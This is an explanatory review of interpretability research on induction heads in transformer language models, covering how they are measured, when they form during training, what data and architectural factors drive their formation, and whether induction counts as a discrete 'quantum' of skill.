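The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. It normally requires two layers because a head computes its attention from the vectors at the two positions it compares. Without the earlier head, the vector at "Kovacs" would contain no information about the word before it.

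*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. In two-layer models, Redwood replaced each head's attention with an idealised version based on the textbook description and measured how much of the loss difference from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, it recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, simple matching recovered about 65 percent, and matching on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent.

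### How researchers measure induction

The standard test for induction heads uses a string of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, so the model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes from each token in the copy to the token that followed it in the original. A perfect induction head scores 1. With a string of 50 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues also require the head's output to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying, but many studies track only prefix matching.

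The in-context learning score is measured on the whole model, as its average loss on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th. If these losses are 2.6 and 3.0 nats, the score is −0.4, so the extra context multiplies the probability of the correct token by a geometric average of about 1.5. The score includes everything a model gains from a longer context, such as information about the topic, so a change in it does not by itself show that induction heads have formed.

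### The 2022 observations

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through one training run each. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the benefit from extra context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Prefix-matching scores jumped over the same period. In a series of smaller models, the change came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. Ordinary one-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from the extra context.

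The average training loss also briefly fell faster, producing a small bump in the curve. Under the quanta hypothesis, a single quantum should be visible in the average loss only if it is extremely common, as copying plausibly is.

The loss fell on some tokens and rose on others. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the last token of "Dursleys" fell sharply, because the name had appeared before. The loss on "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then and the model now predicted it again. This example shows why learning a skill can raise the loss on some tokens, as Chang and colleagues saw in their training curves.

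After the window, the in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats and was about the same in tiny models as in the largest. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. A flat score therefore doesn't mean a model has stopped learning to use context.

### Timing in newer models

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examined 22 public checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 410 million. In both, the induction circuit formed between 1 and 4 billion tokens into training, which agrees well with the 2022 results.

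Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three larger models. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, and Xu lists OLMo 1B and OLMoE as trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. OLMoE uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted the heads that pay more than 50 times as much attention to the correct earlier token as to other positions. Pythia had at least three such heads by about 6 billion training tokens, OLMo by about 23 billion and OLMoE by about 20 billion.

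These dates are upper limits. Xu's main comparison includes no Pythia checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check in the same study shows a head with a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed much earlier. In OLMo, two of the three heads in the final circuit had passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens. The circuit still seems to have taken longer to complete in OLMo than in Pythia, but the comparison has only one run of each model, so the training text is only one possible reason.

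### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. In trained models, many heads put most of it on the first token of the text, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. Sinks and induction heads both appear during training, and Xu notes that discussions sometimes treat them as one event. In Pythia 1B, they look simultaneous at the checkpoints Xu used, since both are absent at 1.1 billion tokens and present at 6.3 billion.

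In OLMo, the two events are clearly separate. The share of heads acting as sinks was zero at 52 billion tokens, 7 percent at 117 billion and 70 percent at 264 billion. Mistaking this jump for the induction transition would date the transition at least ten times too late. In OLMoE, the share rose more gradually, from 3.5 percent at 20 billion tokens to 42 percent at 104 billion and 51 percent at 419 billion.

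Xu concludes that in the two models trained on DCLM, induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks, measured in tokens. That figure compares when the first three induction heads appear with when half of all heads are sinks. If the threshold for sinks is lowered to 10 percent of heads, the gap shrinks to a factor of two in OLMoE but is still at least fivefold in OLMo. The safer conclusion is that sinks keep spreading long after the induction circuit is in place.

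### A formula for the start of formation

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether training settings determine when induction heads appear. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on up to 1 billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size (B, the number of sequences per update) and the context size (C, the number of tokens per sequence). For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the highest prefix-matching score over training and took the first bend as the emergence point. This bend marks the start of the score's rise, so it should come before any date based on fully formed heads.

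Across 35 models, including six from Pythia, the number of updates before this point was approximately

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

and the number of tokens is U × B × C. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23 percent but increases the number of tokens by about 55 percent. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 400 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is shortly before the formation period in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*.

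Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the fit, because both numbers contain the factor B × C, which varied about 4,000-fold between models. Their cross-validation is a fairer test. When they fitted the formula to four fifths of the models, it explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the number of updates for the rest, which is still a good fit for a formula with three fitted constants.

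Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads emerged in models from 50 million to nearly 7 billion parameters. This is consistent with the assumption that learning time depends on the data and not on model size. However, the evidence above 350 million parameters comes only from the Pythia models, which were all trained with the same batch size and context size.

The formula is less accurate for the small models from 2022. They processed about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens. With those settings, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge near 0.4 billion tokens, but the observed change began around 1 billion. One possible reason is that the formula has no term for the learning rate, which did not reach its full value until 1.5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that very long contexts delay formation by making the right match harder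 to find.

### Repeated word pairs

Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities to find out which property of text makes induction heads form. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the old dog and the old cat", two of the seven tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "the" is followed by "old", as before, but the second "old" is followed by "cat" instead of "dog", so the reliability is 1/2.

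They trained 60 models on artificial text whose word pairs came from real web pages, with a different combination of frequency and reliability for each model. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough. The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 37 percent at a frequency of 10 percent, and about 89 percent at a frequency of 1 percent. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Text with a frequency of 10 percent and a reliability of 90 percent contains as many repeated pairs as text with these values swapped, but only the first produced induction heads.

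This is evidence against a simple rule in which the number of useful examples decides whether a model learns a skill. It is still consistent with models learning skills in order of total benefit, since copying helps less each time if it is usually wrong.

The evidence on timing is weaker. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of natural-text passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster once it had started rising. The rise also tended to start earlier (rank correlation −0.64), but with so few runs this could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

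Batch size had a much clearer effect on the number of examples needed. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the rise began after about 53 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 430 million with a batch size of 512. The text was the same, so the second model had processed about eight times as many repeated pairs by then, a difference that a fixed number of required examples can't explain.

Comparing induction with other skills makes the problem worse. In 1,024-token passages from the Pile, between 28 and 36 percent of tokens complete a repeated pair, depending on the tokenization. A Pythia model would therefore have seen more than 200 million such pairs by the predicted emergence point. Many, such as "of the", are easy to predict without copying, so the number of useful examples is smaller. But if every quantum needed 200 million examples, a run of 300 billion tokens would be too short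 to learn anything that helps on fewer than one token in 1,500.

Induction is a very common skill, and models learn it early, as the hypothesis predicts, but much later than its frequency alone would suggest. A plausible reason is that the model must build two attention heads that work together. These experiments follow only one skill, so none of them directly tests the order in which models learn skills.

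### How abrupt the change is

A change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens looks like a vertical step on a linear axis covering 300 billion, because it takes up less than 1 percent of the width. On a logarithmic axis starting at Pythia's first update, the same run covers about 17 doublings, and the change takes up one of them. It is still steep compared with other learning, since most of the change in induction happens within a doubling or tripling of the data, versus an 81-fold increase for a word in Frank's models.

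Dense checkpoints show intermediate stages of induction head formation. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 million tokens, so the window from 1 to 3 billion tokens contains about 40 snapshots. Their larger models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, taken whenever the amount of training doubled. In those with 16 layers or fewer, just one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, too few to show the shape of the change. Pythia's public checkpoints have a similar gap. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found them too coarse and retrained the 14-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The induction scores of a few heads rose while the others stayed inactive. Soon afterwards, small changes to the weights became more likely to affect the losses on matching repeated passages together.

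Individual heads don't all follow the same curve. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studied a model in which the prefix-matching scores of 12 of 128 heads rose above 80 percent early in training and then declined. Xu found that only about a third of the heads overlapped between those that first passed the threshold and the final set. The ability to copy appears early and lasts, but the set of heads responsible for it keeps changing.

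Heads can also develop more gradually than the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes controlled experiments by Singh and others in which many heads slowly became more induction-like. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and together they produced a sharp change in performance. The quanta hypothesis proposes the reverse, that many sharp changes add up to a smooth curve.

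Some of the preparation may happen before any score changes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training rather than concentrated around the jump. It concludes that progress accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold, much as Barak and colleagues found for parity.

Attempts to see this progress inside the heads have had mixed results. In Pythia 1B, the outputs of the head that later became the top induction head were already much more varied by 0.5 billion training tokens, before the head showed any preference for the correct token. But Xu's measure of variety also rises in heads that never do induction. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* could not reliably identify from the weights, before the circuit formed, which head would become the previous-token head.

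Induction heads start to form at about the same point in repeated runs. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds at each of six settings, and the standard deviation of the emergence point was between about 2 and 16 percent. The heads that become induction heads can differ between runs. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three ordinary runs of the same model had no induction heads in the same place. This is compatible with a shared quantum, because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training.

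The timing is consistent, whereas the PolyPythias runs learned to complete Baherwani and colleagues' repeated string at widely varying steps. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since a head can attend to the right token well before that token becomes the model's top prediction. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, however, copying accuracy on random strings rose only slightly later than the attention scores. A model can therefore have working induction heads and still fail on a particular string that it should be able to copy.

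## What causes induction heads to form and whether they are one skill

Watching a model train shows when its induction heads form, but not why. To find the causes, researchers have changed the architecture, fixed parts of the circuit in advance, and removed or repeated particular pieces of text.

### A shortcut in the architecture

An induction head normally relies on an earlier head to record which token came before each position. Olsson and colleagues built a transformer that supplies this record by design. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. In their "smeared key" design, the key at position j becomes

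s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With s near 0, the position of "Kovacs" carries the key of "Anna", so a head that searches for "Anna" finds "Kovacs" directly.

With this change, one-layer models gained the benefit from long contexts that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This weakens a rival explanation raised by Olsson and colleagues, that the sudden improvement might mark the point where a model learns to pass information between layers in general, which would help many mechanisms at once. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so this can't explain its improvement. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that larger models could still depend on other mechanisms too.

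The experiment also shows that frequency alone doesn't determine when the heads form, because changing the architecture didn't alter the number of repeated pairs in the text. In Minniti and colleagues' terms, the change lowered the conditional complexity of induction.

### Fixing parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires induction. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, then repeats one character, and the model has to predict its label. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The model soon learned to answer with one of the two labels it had just seen, which gave it 50 percent accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped to almost zero.

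To find the cause of the plateau, the researchers "clamped" parts of the circuit, fixing their activations at ideal values from the first step and training only the rest. Clamping the previous-token head's attention pattern changed little. When they clamped everything the first layer contributes, a plateau remained, but the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly from the start when only copying was left to learn, and fairly smoothly when only matching was left.

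Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop in loss comes from the interaction of three parts, which record the previous token, match the current token against those records, and copy the answer to the output. Using more kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit.

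The second layer had eight heads, most of them redundant. The strongest solved the task alone with about 98 percent accuracy, and the other seven together did equally well. The gradual growth of many heads, which Barez and colleagues emphasise, therefore can't fully explain the sudden drop. The plateau and drop also occurred when Singh and colleagues trained a network with only one active head in the second layer.

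### How smooth growth produces a sudden drop

Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a toy model in which three quantities multiply. In a simplified version, the model has three numbers, a, b and c, and their product should equal 1. Its loss is

½ (1 − abc)²

Under gradient descent, a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc), so it hardly moves while b and c are small. If all three start at 0.1, they grow together as follows:

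| Time | Each number | Product | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.984 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.106 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.417 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.909 | 0.01 |

In the first half of the run, each number doubles but the error falls by less than 2 percent. Most of the improvement comes in the last fifth, although no number ever jumps. If b and c are held at 1, a grows at the rate 1 − a, and the squared error falls without a plateau, from 0.81 to 0.11 by time 1 and to about 0.01 by time 2.

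The plateau therefore comes from the need for all three factors, much as in the parity networks of Barak and colleagues.

### A transformer with 19 quantities

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out this interaction for a simplified two-layer transformer. The model is given N pairs of an item and a label, all random vectors, and must then give the label of one of the items. With 64-dimensional vectors, it has 114,688 weights, but 19 numbers describe them completely throughout training if they start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. The proof relies on the fact that rotating all the items or labels leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient has no preferred direction.

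In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label with the matching record, and the third sends the retrieved label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the loss followed nearly the same curve and fell slightly sooner, so nothing else had to be learned first in this setting.

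They also proved that the three numbers always grow in the same order, under some further assumptions:

1. **Output.** Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up a share of roughly 1/N, so passing labels to the output already helps a little. This takes a time proportional to N.
2. **Matching.** The untrained first layer also gives each label a faint trace of its item. Two weak signals now multiply, so the gradient is proportional to 1/N² and learning takes a time proportional to N².
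3. **Previous token.** With the other two in place, the first layer has a strong gradient and learns quickly.

The total time grows as N² when N is large, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. Experimental results with the simplified model matched this.

In the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context length delays induction heads by about 30 percent, measured in training tokens. This agrees with the theory in direction, but the effect is much weaker, perhaps because the useful match in real text is often nearby. Longer contexts still reduce the number of updates needed, because each update contains more tokens.

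The parts may also form in a different order in language models, where knowing the previous token also helps with other tasks, such as joining the fragments of a word. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested the effect of previous-token information alone by taking a layer's output that contained it from a partly trained model and inserting it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that matched best after the insertion were also among the best in the trained model, so random starting weights may partly decide which heads specialise in induction.

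### Removing and repeating influential text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* looked for the training text that causes induction heads to form in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. It estimated how much each passage seen while the heads were forming strengthened a particular head, then retrained the models with the most influential passages removed or repeated. Removing up to 10 percent of the passages delayed the heads' formation, and repeating influential passages sped it up. Removing or repeating random passages had little effect.

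The influential text was highly repetitive and included LaTeX, XML, code and meaningless strings. The top tenth of passages accounted for up to half of the total influence. Influential passages from before or after the jump also had an effect when the researchers moved them into it, which fits their even spread over training. No special text seems to trigger the change. The altered models ended up with similar induction scores, so the influential passages mainly affected how fast induction heads formed.

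Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the passages in the window. This isn't very surprising, because about 50 of the 1,024 passages in a Pythia batch would remain at each step, with roughly 30,000 repeated word pairs. Random removal also leaves the frequency of such pairs unchanged. The experiment is evidence that induction heads don't need a fixed number of examples to form, but it doesn't test whether frequency matters.

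Synthetic text based on the influential patterns raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent at all four model sizes. Patterns identified with the smallest model helped the largest model more than those identified with the largest model. This supports the assumption that models of different sizes learn the same skill, at least over this range of sizes.

### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* directly changed how often a model is trained to predict repeated word pairs. It trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens but ignored the loss on the 31.7 percent of tokens that completed a word pair already seen in the same context. The method is called Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

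By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random strings was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's. Only one of its heads ever scored above 80 percent on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Training for a control model ignored the same number of tokens, but chose them at random. At step 5,000, the control repeated random strings with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the Hapax model. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens training ignored, not how many.

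However, Hapax training teaches the model that copying is usually wrong, not just useless, because whenever a word recurs and the loss is counted, the next word differs from the one that followed it before. Of the ten heads that matched best, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to. A model trained on text with fewer repeated pairs might have kept more of the skill.

The researchers then tested 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, that require the model to infer a rule from five examples. In one version of the test, the correct answer could appear among the examples, which rewards copying, while in the other it never appeared. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

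| Tasks | Ordinary, answer may appear | Hapax, answer may appear | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

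The Hapax model did about as well overall as the ordinary one, and better when the answer was excluded from the examples. Part of that advantage is probably artificial, since copying from the examples is then always wrong and the Hapax model had learned to avoid copying. But the results show that a model can learn to infer rules from examples without the usual burst of induction-head formation. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. A weak form of induction might still be necessary for this learning, since the Hapax model could copy to some extent.

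These findings also narrow the claim in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that induction heads drive in-context learning. The paper found that speeding up or delaying the heads' formation also changed how much the models gained from a long context, and it presents this as causal evidence. But much of that gain comes from copying. When the Hapax researchers measured the gain only at tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement.

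### Heads that copy meanings or carry out tasks

Copying seems to involve at least two skills. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a word spans several tokens, an ordinary induction head attends to the next token. Other heads attend to the word's last token and seem to copy the meaning of the whole word. To find them, Feucht and colleagues inserted each head's output into a context without the word and measured whether this made the word's second token more likely. The heads that scored highest on this test overlapped little with those that copied random tokens.

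In Llama 2, disabling the token-copying heads destroyed the ability to repeat nonsense but left translation largely intact, while disabling the concept-copying heads had the opposite effect. Without its strongest token-copying heads, Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop more compactly when it should have repeated it. The separation between the two kinds of head was less clear in Pythia. They also may not develop independently, because some concept-copying heads in OLMo 2 scored highly on token copying earlier in training.

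Function-vector heads are a third kind. Their output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving antonyms, and adding this output while the model processes another prompt can make it perform that task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models. The top 2 percent of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples only about as much as disabling random heads did. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it much more.

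In Pythia, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, though these timings are rough because Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints. Many function-vector heads had first been induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax models, which suggests that a model doesn't need strong induction to learn that mechanism.

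### Whether induction is a quantum

Induction clearly meets one part of the definition, because a single rule helps predict many different tokens. It is also close to all-or-nothing in ordinary training, since models have either hardly any of the skill or nearly all of it for most of the run and move between the two fairly quickly. But the Hapax model ended training with a weak version, so intermediate levels can last when the text gives less reason to copy.

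Whether induction is indivisible depends on whether we consider its performance or its mechanism. The three parts of the circuit are of little use for copying unless all are present, so they perform like one unit. But the mechanism is divisible, because researchers can supply one part and train the others, and different properties of the data delay different parts. The record of the previous token also has other uses. If every separately learnable part is a quantum, induction is three quanta whose benefits multiply, whereas the scaling derivation assumes that benefits add.

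Induction only loosely fits the prediction that models learn the most common quanta first. With the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured, the most common quantum should help on about 8 percent of tokens. Copying could help on up to 31.7 percent, so induction would probably rank first even if three quarters of those tokens were easy to predict without it. But models don't learn it first. Until induction heads form, the loss of small multilayer models follows that of a one-layer model, which can't learn induction but can learn word frequencies and common word pairs, each of which helps on far fewer tokens than induction.

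Induction is therefore a reasonable example of a quantum in the weaker sense of a skill with two fairly stable levels, but it is weak evidence of how many other skills are like it. It is unusual in being common enough to cause a bump in the average loss, which is partly why researchers noticed it. It also stores nothing about particular tokens, whereas facts must share limited space in the weights. And because its performance depends on the product of its parts, partial progress barely lowers the loss, unlike with most language skills. Function-vector heads show no comparable jump, and their scores in Pythia were still rising gradually when training ended.
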